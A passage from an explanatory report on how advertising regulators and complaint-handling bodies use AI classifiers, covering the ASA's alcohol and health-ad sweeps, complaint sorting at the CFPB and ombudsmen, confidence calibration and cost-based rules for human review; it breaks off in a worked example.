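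People who play a significant role in alcohol advertisements must not be, or seem to be, under 25, and a similar rule applies to gambling advertisements. For the ASA's *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026), the system captured about 13,000 advertisements and found human faces in 4,841. An age-prediction model flagged people who might be under 30, and technicians then judged whether those people were, or seemed, under 25. The extra five years are a safety margin, so an advertisement still reaches a technician if the model takes a 24-year-old for 28. The margin also produces more false flags.

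The technicians rated 1.7% of the advertisements with faces as clear breaches and 7.8% as possible ones. The other 90.6% were unlikely breaches, and this group appears to include every advertisement the age model did not flag. The ASA does not report a miss rate for the model. A face also cannot show whether somebody who looks 30 is really 24. The ASA used other clues to age, such as tagged university accounts.

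Other breaches depend on facts outside the advertisement. Tommee Tippee advertised Colicsoothe as "Expertly engineered to prevent colic, gas, and reflux". The ASA upheld a complaint after the company admitted that it held no documentary evidence of prevention in babies who did not already have colic. The same words might have been acceptable if the company had held good trials. Browne Jacobson's *ASA monthly insights July 2026* (2026) reports that two airlines lost cases that month for a similar reason. They had invited passengers to offset their carbon emissions, but couldn't show that the schemes fully offset the emissions of specific flights. The ASA's count of five airline breaches covers "clearly non-compliant" advertisements, so it might not include cases like these.

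Missing facts can also make a lawful advertisement look like a breach. Since January 2026, UK rules based on a nutrient score have restricted advertisements for "less healthy" food. A screening tool that judged by appearance might well flag an influencer's post for German Donor Kebab, which showed a burrito, a kebab and other dishes. The ASA cleared the post after the company supplied nutrient calculations, according to Mondaq's *It's Official*. Conversely, the ASA upheld a complaint about an M&M's advertisement that showed only the brand's cartoon characters and no food. Mondaq's *HFSS* explains that it did so because one character was oval and only Peanut M&M's are oval. An AI would need to know the product range to catch this breach.

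Whether an advertisement breaks the rules sometimes depends on when or where it appears. Simple Online Pharmacy advertised a waiting list for a weight-loss tablet on 1 June 2026, ten days before the UK authorised the first such tablet, so the advertisement promoted an unlicensed medicine. After authorisation, the separate ban on promoting prescription-only medicines applied. Another pharmacy invited customers to "pre-order" a tablet in a pop-up on its website, which a system that captured only its paid advertisements would miss. Domino's lost a case over a cookie advertisement because it appeared in a YouTube video about Minecraft, a game popular with children. Mondaq's *ASA Monthly Insights August 2025* (2025) reports that Domino's had excluded signed-in users under 18 and YouTube's content for children, but the ASA did not consider this sufficient.

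The table sets out typical errors for each kind of breach. The errors are illustrations rather than documented cases.

| What decides the case | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Required words, such as alcoholic strength | The words are there, but in print too small for the software | The software mistakes another number for the strength |
| Overall impression, such as an implied medicine | A lawful diet plan uses similar language | A new euphemism is not in the prompt or word list |
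| The advertiser's evidence | A bold claim has good trials behind it | A modest, plausible claim has nothing behind it |
| Facts about the product | A burger looks unhealthy but scores well | A cartoon stands for a restricted product |
| The audience | A colourful advertisement reaches only adults | A plain advertisement runs beside a children's video |

For the claims in the last three rows, a technician who sees only the advertisement has to guess, as the AI does, and if both make the same wrong guess, the AI's answer counts as correct. The AI's flag can therefore only be a reason to ask the advertiser for evidence, and the reference answer has to wait for the reply.

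### The health sweep

The ASA's report on health advertising, published on 1 October 2026, fits this more modest role. According to Lewis Silkin, the ASA scanned 300,000 advertisements and used the results to choose seven priority areas, some as narrow as colic and reflux in babies. The firm's summary doesn't give precision or recall, but they would matter less here than in the alcohol trial, because the AI only has to find enough advertisements to show that an area such as baby products needs attention. The danger is that the AI could miss a whole type of claim, and that area would then appear to have few problems and get lower priority.

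LBC's *Babies at risk of serious harm or even death thanks to adverts* reports that the ASA checked 350 advertisements for baby products, rated 59% (about 207) "high risk" and marked 60 (17%) for follow-up because of possible physical harm. The products included devices that prop up or elevate a baby, although official advice is to put babies to sleep on a flat surface. These figures do not count findings that the advertisements broke the rules, and they cannot be extended to all baby products without knowing how the ASA chose the 350.

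Marketing Beat's *ASA bans ads for prostate supplement and home-testing kits* (2025) describes bans that followed an earlier AI sweep of health advertisements. In March 2026 the ASA banned advertisements by four sellers of menopause products and one that made false claims about polycystic ovary syndrome. More About Advertising's *ASA’s AI sweep of social media reveals menopause rip-off* (2026) reports that, of the menopause sellers, 222 Collective admitted overclaiming and said it was still learning the rules, Lunera accepted that its claims should not have appeared, and Minerva and Nova didn't reply. The code requires advertisers to hold evidence for their claims, so the ASA can rule against a seller that doesn't reply, and it could reach these findings without relying on the AI's assessment of the products.

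Investigations by India's advertising self-regulator offer a comparison, since the published account mentions no use of AI. Bhardwaj, in *Nutraceutical ads lack scientific proof for health claims*, reports that the Advertising Standards Council of India completed investigations of 60 advertisements for health supplements and found all 60 in breach. In 31 cases the advertiser contested the objection but could not supply adequate proof. Some had research on an ingredient but none on the finished product. An AI that read only the advertisement might have accepted a reference to research as proof.

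### Does 96% measure the market?

The ASA presents the alcohol trial as evidence about the industry as well as a test of AI. It announced that the "overwhelming majority of alcohol advertisers are following the rules", and that around 96% of the advertisements were likely to comply. National Technology News' *ASA conducts large scale AI trial to monitor alcohol ads* drops the word "likely" and reports that 96% are following the rules. The trial is good evidence that visible breaches were uncommon in paid alcohol advertising in early 2025. The broader claim about advertisers depends on several assumptions, some of them weak.

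The compliance figure has to account for problems that the AI missed. The ASA says it produced the breakdown after human review and "statistical analysis", which suggests a correction for misses, but it doesn't show the calculation. The 101 likely breaches are 1.7% of 6,000, which rounds to the published 2% without any correction. If the published shares count only problems that the AI caught, the 4% of problem advertisements becomes 4% ÷ 0.65, or about 6%, and compliance falls to about 94%.

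The margin of one percentage point may also be too narrow. If it comes from the unflagged sample, and about 1.5% of unflagged advertisements had a problem, a simple random sample of about 570 would produce a margin of that size. Staff would have found only eight or nine problems in that sample, and the recall estimate would depend on them. Near-identical advertisements from the same campaign would make the estimate even less certain, as shared standard contracts do.

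The model and the technicians judged whether advertisements were compliant from their text and images alone. Section 18 also bars alcohol advertisements from media in which more than a quarter of the audience is under 18, and an advertisement's text and images don't show who saw it. The ASA nevertheless mentions the protection of under-18s as an area where compliance is especially high. The trial supports this for cartoon characters and sweet-themed drinks, but much less for placement.

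The 6,000 advertisements were all paid, so they exclude companies' own posts and much influencer marketing. When the ASA looked at the age of people in alcohol and gambling advertisements, it found the highest risk in those two categories, particularly where brands shared their customers' photographs. That study can't supply the missing figure either, because the ASA chose popular brands with links to youth culture and advertisers with a history of breaches.

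The 96% compliance figure also excludes alcohol-free drinks, although the nearly 6,000 advertisements included them and the ASA's announcement applies the figure to "the ads we reviewed". If 5% of the advertisements were for alcohol-free products (a hypothetical share) and 48% of those had a problem, overall compliance would be about 94%.

The share of advertisements that comply doesn't show how many advertisers break the rules or how many people see bad advertisements. If a supermarket runs hundreds of harmless wine advertisements and 20 small bars run one bad advertisement each, nearly all the advertisements comply even though nearly all the advertisers break the rules. A bad advertisement with a million views also counts the same as one with a hundred. The ASA could address this by publishing the compliance rate by advertiser and by estimated views, alongside the number of flags and the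 size of the unflagged sample.

None of this makes it likely that hidden breaches are widespread in the industry. On the assumptions above, correcting for misses and including alcohol-free drinks would each lower the figure by about two points. The effect of audience and unpaid posts is unknown, and a larger sample of the same paid advertisements wouldn't reveal it.

### Other regulators and reported mistakes

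Few other regulators have described AI checks of advertisements in similar detail. The Banco de Portugal was still developing its check in 2024 and does not appear to have published results since. Checking loan advertisements should be easier in one respect, because they have to contain specific figures, such as the annual percentage rate. But verifying that rate requires the loan's terms, which may be on another page or in the contract.

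The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a campaign against misleading drug advertisements in September 2025 and said it was using AI to help monitor and review them. It does not appear to have published error rates. The FDA has an advantage over the ASA because it approves the official prescribing information for each medicine. An AI can compare an advertisement's claims and warnings with that document, which can settle some questions without the company's evidence. The AI would have to use the version in force when the advertisement ran.

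Documented mistakes in individual cases are hard to find, partly because advertisers never hear about flags that ASA technicians reject, and misses become visible only if somebody complains. The ASA could check each upheld complaint against its archive of captured advertisements. If the advertisement is in the archive but wasn't flagged, the filter missed it, and if it isn't in the archive, the system failed to capture it. These cases would not give a recall rate, because people complain about what annoys them, but they would show the ASA which kinds of breach its AI overlooks.

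## Sorting complaints

Someone has to sort complaints before a regulator can learn from them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which passes consumers' complaints to the financial companies concerned, could not do this by hand. It received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024, and forwarded 97% to a company within a day, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). It forwards many automatically, and its staff review some of the others.

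### One complaint, several labels

Staff need to know which product a complaint concerns, what went wrong, which firm is responsible, how urgent the case is and whether the regulator has the power to deal with it. *Shortchanged* (2024) lists the 18 fields in the CFPB's public database, which records product, issue and company separately. The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, records the area of law and the type of complaint. Poor communication accounted for 24% of complaints in 2025/26 and delay for 22%.

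A single field may need more than one label. Consider an invented complaint: "Someone stole my card, so the bank froze my account. My rent is due on Friday, and a debt collector keeps calling about purchases I never made." It involves two firms and at least three issues, and the rent deadline makes it urgent. If a program labels it only "card fraud", the label is correct, but the complaint won't reach the debt collection team.

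A multi-label classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each category, so it can label one complaint as both "card fraud" and "frozen account". Staff then have to count labels as well as complaints. Suppose a hypothetical 1,000 complaints raise 1,300 issues. A program that gives each complaint one correct label has a precision of 100% but a recall of 77%, because it leaves 300 issues unrecorded.

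### How to be 88% accurate without reading anything

About 5.8 million of the CFPB's complaints in 2025, or 88%, were about credit reporting, the records of how people repay their debts. A program that labeled every complaint "credit reporting" would be 88% accurate but useless, because it would find none of the 800,000 complaints about cards, mortgages and everything else.

Per-class recall exposes the trick. It is the share of complaints belonging to a category that the program puts there. The macro average adds up these recalls and divides by the number of categories, so that a small category counts as much as a large one:

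macro-average recall = (recall₁ + recall₂ + … + recallₖ) ÷ k

With ten categories, the program's recall is 100% for credit reporting and 0% for the other nine. Its macro average is (100% + 9 × 0%) ÷ 10 = 10%, which is what random guessing would achieve. The table compares it with two invented programs.

| Program | Recall for credit reporting | Recall for each other category | Accuracy | Macro average |
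|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "credit reporting" | 100% | 0% | 88% | 10% |
| Good at credit reporting only | 98% | 40% | 91% | 46% |
| Equally good at everything | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The program with the best macro average has the lowest accuracy. It still isn't ready for use, because it puts 15% of the credit reporting complaints, or 870,000, into other categories. Only 800,000 complaints belong in those categories, and the program sorts 680,000 of them correctly. More than half of the complaints sent to the card and mortgage teams would be about credit reporting. Recall doesn't measure this, so the regulator also needs the precision of each category.

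The macro average is less reliable when some categories have few test complaints. If only 20 test complaints concern money transfers, a different answer on one of them changes the recall for that category by five percentage points. A regulator should publish the figures for each category and the number of test complaints in it.

### Labels chosen by consumers and firms

Consumers choose the product and issue from menus on the CFPB's complaint form. *HiClass* (2021), a paper on classification software that used these complaints as test data, notes that people often leave fields empty or don't use the right keywords. The menu options also overlap, so somebody whose mortgage lender wrongly reports a missed payment could reasonably choose "mortgage" or "credit reporting". If a test treats the consumer's choice as the correct answer, a program can lose marks even when it classifies the complaint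 as an expert would.

Changes to the menus also cause errors. Until August 2023, the CFPB's category for credit reporting included credit repair firms, which charge people to get bad entries removed. The CFPB then moved those firms to a new category for debt and credit management. A program trained on older complaints would keep putting complaints about those firms in the old category. When a category is split, somebody has to reread the old complaints to relabel them, whereas merged categories can be relabeled from a list.

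Labels supplied by firms can be just as inconsistent. The CFPB found that companies had used different definitions of "Closed with non-monetary relief". It says it can't treat the data as a reliable picture of the market until it has dealt with these inconsistencies and with abuse of the complaint system.

Such labels can mislead a program that ranks complaints by importance. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief*, used 176,942 CFPB complaints about bank accounts to predict which customers would get money from the firm. About 15% did. They trained their program on the earliest 80% of complaints and tested it on the rest. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen complaint that led to payment scores higher than one that did not. Its AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for a program that used only the words of the complaint. Guessing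 would give 0.5.

The bank's name was one of the strongest predictors. Bank of America typically paid in 30% to 50% of cases and Capital One in fewer than 15%. Wang and her co-authors suggest that regulators could use such a model as an early warning. But if a regulator used the scores to decide which complaints to read first, Capital One customers would go to the back of the queue, whatever had happened to them.

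### Tests of complaint classifiers

Wang and colleagues mention two recent studies of large language models that sort complaints by category. Roumeliotis, Tselikas and Nasiopoulos (2025) found that some models did well without any labelled examples. Pradhan, Vemprala and Gudigantala (2026) got better results by adding relevant examples to the prompt. Wang and colleagues give no scores for either study and mention no expert check of the labels. If the reference answers were the CFPB's own categories, which consumers choose from a menu, a high score would mainly show that a model's labels matched consumers' choices.

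*Learning Dispute Structure for Settlement Prediction in Financial ADR* (2026) also tried a language model, partly because only 3,042 of its 10,307 financial disputes were labeled by type. The prompt included the five most similar past cases with their labels. This avoids training a model, but a mistake in an old label can carry over to the new case.

The most detailed test with expert-checked labels used older kinds of model. *AI Appeals Processor* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a system that sorts Russian-language letters from citizens to a government agency into complaints, applications and proposals. Three experts checked and corrected the labels staff had given to 10,000 letters, and agreed well with one another (Fleiss' kappa 0.81). On 1,500 letters kept for testing, the staff's original labels were right 67% of the time. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 72%, a small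 neural network 78% and BERT, an early language model that developers can train to classify text, 82%. The agency chose the small network because its data centre had no graphics processors and the network was quicker to retrain.

| Correct type | Sorted as complaint | Sorted as application | Sorted as proposal | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint (570) | 445 | 86 | 39 | 78.1% |
| Application (540) | 72 | 410 | 58 | 75.9% |
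| Proposal (390) | 33 | 42 | 315 | 80.8% |

The macro average is 78.3%, almost the same as the accuracy, because the three types are similar in size. Nearly half of the 330 errors are mix-ups between complaints and applications. Russian law defines both so broadly that a letter reporting a fault and asking for a repair can count as either.

Beskorovainyi examined 100 of the errors and found that 42 letters had two purposes, such as reporting a broken lift and asking someone to mend it. If the same share applies to all 330 errors, about 139 letters had two purposes. If the program had named one of the two purposes each time, and either had counted as correct, its accuracy would have been about 87%. A better model could not have gained those nine points, because the office allowed only one label per letter.

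The results have several weaknesses. The experts corrected existing labels instead of labelling the letters from scratch, which probably inflated the staff's 67%. Near-identical letters may have appeared in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the models' scores. The software also deleted words like "not" before classification, so "they repaired it" and "they did not repair it" could look the same. Beskorovainyi led development of the commercial product, although he is open about its limits. He reports that a later audit judged more than 95% of classifications correct, but warns against comparing this with the 78%, because the auditors could see the program's answer and the model had been retrained.

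Catch-all categories also cause errors. In the Russian study's separate test of seven subject areas, "miscellaneous" had the lowest score. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for sending messages to the right department, found that 54 of one model's 73 errors involved "other". Such categories are hard to learn because their members have nothing in common except not fitting elsewhere. Regulators should still read the complaints placed in these categories, since they may include new types of fraud.

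### Systems in use

Regulators and ombudsmen publish much less about complaint sorting than Beskorovainyi does. The Banco de Portugal's 70% accuracy figure covers other tasks as well as sorting. The CFPB reports how quickly it forwards complaints but does not appear to publish how often it sends them to the wrong place.

The Legal Ombudsman introduced automated triage, or initial sorting, in 2025. Its board paper *An update on LeO's digital transformation strategy* (2026) credits the system with clearing backlogs quickly and improving data quality. The paper gives no error rate and doesn't explain whether AI or fixed rules do the sorting. The backlog would also shrink if the system sorted cases quickly but wrongly. The office could measure the errors without much extra work, because a senior ombudsman already assesses every complaint it accepts and decides whether it needs an investigation.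 The office could check the system's output against those decisions, if the ombudsman made them without seeing that output.

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, uses AI to help its investigators but leaves decisions to people. Its chief operating officer, Harris (2026), gives no error rates for sorting in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*. The service also plans a registration stage to check that a complaint is within its powers before a caseworker receives it, according to LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*. If AI did this check, caseworkers would notice complaints it wrongly accepted, but wrongful rejections would be hard to detect because consumers who are turned away may give up.

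### What a wrong label costs

Sending a complaint to the wrong team can do more damage than giving it the wrong topic. A complaint with the wrong topic can still reach somebody who solves the problem, and one error hardly affects a national statistic. But the Legal Ombudsman can refuse complaints that arrive after its time limits, and Legal Futures' *One in four complaints to Legal Ombudsman outside new time limits* shows how common late complaints are. A consumer whose letter spends two months at the wrong office may lose the right to an investigation.

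An office's own figures may not show the delay caused by sending a complaint to the wrong company. The CFPB now counts a complaint as backlogged only after it has waited more than 30 days for action, so a complaint sent promptly to the wrong company isn't counted and appears to have been handled successfully.

A sorting error can be especially harmful when it marks a vulnerable person's case as routine. Harris warns that rigid automated systems at financial firms might miss signs of vulnerability. *Shortchanged* searched CFPB complaints for financial abuse by a partner, which has no separate field in the database. If a woman complains about a debt that her husband took out in her name, the label "debt collection" would be accurate but would not show that she may be in danger.

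An office can compare these errors by estimating how many of each kind it makes and how much harm each one does. In an invented example, an office receives 10,000 complaints, and its tool gives 1,000 of them (10%) the wrong topic. The tool sends 200 (2%) to the wrong team, and staff redirect 180 of these in time, so 20 miss a deadline. People at serious risk send 100 (1%) of the complaints, and the tool marks ten of these as routine.

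| Error | Number | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong topic in the statistics | 1,000 | £2 | £2,000 |
| Wrong team until a deadline passes | 20 | £500 | £10,000 |
| Vulnerable person's case marked routine | 10 | £5,000 | £50,000 |

The last row accounts for about 1% of the errors and 81% of the cost. If a supplier's new version halved the number of wrong topics but overlooked 15 vulnerable people instead of ten, it would make far fewer errors, but the total cost would rise from £62,000 to £86,000.

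The £5,000 puts a price on somebody's distress or danger, so nobody can measure it directly. Managers have to choose the figure, and they should do so openly and try other values. Even at £1,000 per case, overlooking the ten people would cost as much as missing the 20 deadlines. If managers choose no figure and buy the most accurate tool, they are in effect treating all errors as equally costly.

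### Complaints written with AI

Consumers now often get help from a chatbot. In October 2026 the Legal Ombudsman published research called *AI and complaints*. Rose (2026), in *LeO*, reports that 51% of the complaint files the Ombudsman reviewed showed signs of AI use. The office reviewed 100 randomly chosen files and another 100 about buying and selling homes. If the 51% covers all 200, it gives too much weight to property cases. If it covers only the random 100, the 95% interval is about 41% to 61%.

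The signs included heavy use of bold text, legal references that nobody could substantiate and the lack of a clear request. Some people write like that without AI, and a careful user of AI may leave no such signs, so the share of complaints written by AI could be higher or lower than 51%. *AI-Generated Complaints* (2026), an article by the law firm Shakespeare Martineau, calls detection tools unreliable and warns that they may be unfair to multilingual, disabled or neurodivergent people.

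AI also affects which complaints arrive. The Legal Ombudsman commissioned a survey of 2,196 adults, in which 22% had made or considered a formal complaint about a regulated service in the past year. Of these, 54% had used AI to help, including 70% of under-35s but only 16% of over-55s. Among people who used it to decide whether to complain, 47% said it had influenced them not to and 32% said it had influenced them to go ahead. Because of the age difference, a classifier that handled AI-written text badly would make more mistakes with young people's complaints.

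Offices that handle complaints describe several changes in the text itself:

- Length: professional representatives have sent the Financial Ombudsman Service AI-generated submissions of more than 200 pages in reply to a six-page provisional decision, Harris reports.
- Repetition: one point can look like several when AI restates it in different words, as Mondaq's *When Members Use AI* explains for pension complaints.
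- Wrong recipient: AI sometimes names the wrong organisation as responsible, according to National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints*.
- Duplicates: the CFPB believes that AI agents help people flood it with "duplicative and spurious" complaints, as Orrick reports.

Each of these could plausibly confuse a classifier. The small network in the Russian study reads at most 256 words or word fragments, so it would ignore nearly all of a 200-page submission. Repetition could lead a multi-label program to report issues that the consumer never had. Duplicates can inflate test scores, and they also make complaint counts reflect how many messages software can send. But AI is only one possible reason for the rising numbers. The CFPB also blames credit repair firms and social media influencers, and Rosenbaum notes in *Generative complaints* that direct evidence about AI's role is limited.

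Legal language in complaints may also cause sorting errors. *The New Pro Se* (2026) studied complaints that people without lawyers filed in US federal courts. Among free-text complaints, those that appeared to be AI-written had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 3.98 in those from before ChatGPT. If a classifier has learned to associate the name of a credit reporting law with credit reporting complaints, it could misfile a complaint about a stolen card because a chatbot cited that law.

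Complaints on the courts' set forms did not show the same increase in citations. Those that appeared to be AI-written had 4.44 per 1,000 words, slightly fewer than the 5.08 in earlier ones. This somewhat supports Shakespeare Martineau's advice to ask separately what happened, when, who was involved and what the person wants. A program could then sort the complaint mainly by the answer to "What happened?" and ignore most of the legal argument.

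No regulator appears to have tested whether its classifier sorts AI-written complaints less accurately than others. The closest evidence is from *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), which tested decisions about remedies, not topics. Two language models rewrote CFPB complaints in 36 styles, meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, education and social status, without changing the facts. Three AI systems then decided whether each complainant should get money, some other help or nothing. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time.

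The systems mostly responded to the facts. Changing facts that mattered to the remedy had at least 49 times as much effect as changing the style, and differences between groups of writers were no more than half a percentage point. But some of the style rewrites also altered the facts. Two other models checked a sample, and one found significant changes in 3.3% of it and the other in 11.7%. Decisions still varied among the rewrites that both models passed.

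Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This removed most of the gaps linked to education and social status for one system, but reversed two of the gaps for another. The rewriting did not make decisions on individual complaints more consistent. An office that plans to have AI tidy up long complaints before sorting them should therefore test that step too.

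A regulator could run a similar test on its own classifier. Staff would take a few hundred complaints from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, check their labels, and have a chatbot rewrite each one as a long legal letter. An expert would confirm that the facts were unchanged, and staff would then compare how the classifier sorts the two versions in each category. The test would miss some effects of real use, because consumers give chatbots their own instructions and may leave out or exaggerate facts. To measure those effects, the regulator would also need experts to label a random sample of current complaints.

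## Which outputs a technician should review

Whether a technician should review an output depends on the tool's error rate, how much harm an error would do, how much work a review takes and how often reviews catch errors. An office therefore can't decide which complaints a technician should read from its classifier's error rate alone. A tool that proposes fines may need constant review even if it is wrong only 1% of the time, while one that is wrong 5% of the time may need no review if it only fills in a statistic.

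### The review rule

Call the chance that an output is wrong q, and the loss if nobody corrects it L. Without review, the expected loss is q × L. With review, the office pays the cost c every time. The reviewer catches an error with probability r, so an expected loss of q × (1 − r) × L remains. Review is worthwhile when

c + q × (1 − r) × L < q × L

which simplifies to

q × r × L > c

Suppose a complaint sent to the wrong team costs €200, a review costs €6 and reviewers catch 80% of errors (invented figures). Review then pays when q, the chance of an error, is above 6 ÷ (0.8 × 200) = 3.75%. If q is 5%, each €6 review prevents an expected €8 of loss. If q is 2%, it prevents only €3.20, and the office would do better to spend the money elsewhere.

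For a wrongly imposed sanction that costs a firm €50,000, the same calculation with a €6 review gives a threshold of 0.015%, or about one error in 6,700. A proper check of a sanction costs more than that. If it takes a lawyer half a day and costs €300, the threshold is 0.75%. A wrong topic label in a national statistic might do only €2 of damage. Review could then prevent at most €1.60 of loss, so it wouldn't pay even if the label were certain to be wrong. It is cheaper to correct the total from a sample, as Relins and Birks did with the police logs.

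The rule compares one kind of review with no review, so it doesn't show which kind is best. A quick glance that costs €1 and catches 20% of errors is worthwhile at any error chance above 2.5%, a lower threshold than the full review's. But at an error chance of 10%, the glance gains €3 per complaint and the full review gains €10. Reviewers can also spoil correct outputs. If they spoiled 1% of them, at the same €200 per mistake, the full review would pay only above an error chance of about 4.9%.

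When an office decides whether an output is worth reviewing, it should count the consumer's wait as well as the technician's time. It can easily overlook the wait because it only pays the technician's salary. It may also leave out part of L, because most of the loss from an error falls on people outside the office.

Engineers have used a version of this rule since 1970, when C. K. Chow published it for pattern-recognition systems. Chow's rule sets the cost of an error at 1 and refers a case to a person when the probability of the best answer is no higher than 1 minus the cost of review. With the figures above, the cost of review is 6 ÷ 200 = 0.03, so the system would refer any case at or below 97%. The review rule gives a threshold of 96.25% because it allows for reviewers who miss errors. The cost can differ from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). The system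 only has to determine which side of the threshold a case falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 80%, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

Chow assumed that the probabilities were known. In practice a model estimates them, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, warns that his rule is not appropriate for inexact scores. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes one remedy, which is to set a separate threshold for each class. A regulator has reason to do this anyway, because wrongly clearing an advertisement and wrongly flagging one do different amounts of harm.

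### Confidence and calibration

Nobody knows q for a single complaint, so the office has to use the error rate of a group of similar outputs. The model's confidence score is a convenient way to group outputs if someone has tested its calibration. A score is calibrated if it matches the share of correct answers, so that about 90 of every 100 outputs with 90% confidence are right.

The confidence scores that language models state in words or numbers often fail this test. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 how sure they were of their answers to six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88%, but 79% of the answers were correct. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. On one hard task, guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves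 a 34.2% chance of being right but were right 9.6% of the time. This pattern is especially bad for a regulator because the difficult complaints are the ones a technician most needs to see.

Buying a newer model doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them by the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and a model that guessed among four options and reported 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 did worse. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367, behind older Google models, because it repeatedly reported 80% to 100% confidence in wrong answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated,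 but this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the two models both scored 0.103 to three decimal places and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The questions, which cover topics such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid, are also very different from complaints about banks.

An office should therefore test a model's confidence on its own labelled items. Staff group the items by stated confidence and count the correct answers in each group. If only 88% of the answers given with 95% confidence are correct, the office treats a stated 95% as 88%. Each group needs a reasonable number of items. By the rule of three, the office needs 80 items without a single error to conclude that the error rate is below 3.75%.

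The office should also set its threshold after this correction. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) notes that recalibration can change which cases fall above a fixed threshold, even if it leaves their order unchanged. In that example, all the answers were above a 90% threshold before the correction and below it afterwards.

Stated confidence also tends to take only a few different values, a drawback that calibration can't fix. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine models on up to three sets of yes-or-no questions in English. The models ranked their answers fairly well, but the median number of usable score levels was six, and typically 58% of the cases shared one level. In a batch of 10,000 complaints, an office might have to either automate or review 5,800 as a single group. Asking for three decimal places made the ranking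 worse in all six tests, since the extra digits were noise. Asking ten different questions about each case and combining the answers raised the median to 228 levels, but it took ten times as many calls and sometimes worsened the results of strong models.

A single score for a whole reply is even less useful. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends scoring each claim, because a single number averages over very different sentences. For example, a reply might have nine claims scored at 99% and one, about a deadline, at 40%. The average is 93%, but if the errors are independent, the chance that every claim is right is about 37%.

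### What abstention buys

A system abstains when it passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. The share of cases it still decides is its coverage, and the error rate among those cases is its risk. Raising the confidence threshold the system must meet to decide a case usually lowers both coverage and risk.

*Sem-Detect* (2026), a tool that looks for AI-written peer reviews of scientific papers, abstains when its confidence is low because a false accusation is worse than a miss. With a confidence threshold of 0.80, it classified 79% of the reviews automatically and got 94.7% of those right. In a batch of 1,000, that would leave about 42 errors among 790 automatic decisions. Its average confidence was 0.91 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong, which the paper presents as a sign of good calibration. The gap shows that the score separates right answers from wrong ones, but not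 that an answer with a score of 0.91 has a 91% chance of being right.

The table applies several thresholds to an invented batch of 10,000 complaints, 700 of which the tool gets wrong. It assumes that the scores are calibrated and uses the earlier figures of €200 per error, €6 per review and an 80% chance that a review catches an error.

| Automate at or above | Share automated | Errors in the automated part | Errors left after review | Cost of reviews and errors |
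|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100% | 700 (7.0%) | 700 | €140,000 |
| 80% confidence | 90% | 280 (3.1%) | 364 | €78,800 |
| 95% confidence | 75% | 100 (1.3%) | 220 | €59,000 |
| 99% confidence | 50% | 25 (0.5%) | 160 | €62,000 |
| Review everything | 0% | none | 140 | €88,000 |

A threshold of 95% costs the least. Raising it to 99% would send another 2,500 complaints to review, but only 3% of those contain errors, which is below the 3.75% error rate at which review pays for itself.

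A manager could easily set the confidence threshold too low, at 80%. The error rate in the automated part would then be 3.1%, also below 3.75%, but that average includes 1,500 complaints with a confidence between 80% and 95%, and 12% of those are wrong. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) starts from a maximum tolerable risk for the automated part as a whole. Such a limit is easy to explain to a board, but with enough easy cases it can be met even when a small group has a high error rate. The office should therefore apply the review rule to each group it might add to or remove from the automated part. For the same reason, an office can't work out which fields to skip from the finding that 76% of fields on Portuguese funding applications needed no intervention.

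Since 2014, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has used a model to assign standard codes to written reports of workplace injuries. BLS accepts the model's code if its confidence exceeds a preset threshold, and people code the rest. In the first year, the model assigned 26% of the occupation codes and no other types of code. By 2019, it assigned about 85% of all codes. Such a high share makes sense when the codes are used to produce statistics.

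Besides using the score, BLS had its staff code by hand every 2020 case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", because the model's training data predated the pandemic. In 2023, BLS introduced a new classification of injuries. BLS's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* shows that the automated share fell from 95% to 72% for the nature of the injury, and also fell for the other four fields that use that classification. The share rose from 83% to 89% for occupation, which has a separate coding system, so the new codes probably caused the extra work for human coders. These shares don't measure accuracy, because they count all the codes the model assigned, whether or not they were correct.

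### Four policies on one batch

The table of thresholds gave every error the same cost. In the following example, which uses invented figures, the costs differ. The tool flags 600 of the 10,000 complaints as urgent, rejects 500 as outside the office's powers and sends the other 8,900 to ordinary teams. It makes 700 errors: 240 false alarms (€50 each), 400 complaints sent to the wrong team (€200 each), 30 urgent cases treated as ordinary (€5,000 each) and 30 wrongful rejections (€2,000 each). The tool's confidence score was at least 95% for 100 of these errors: 10 false alarms, 65 complaints sent to the wrong team, 15 missed urgent cases and 10 wrongful rejections.

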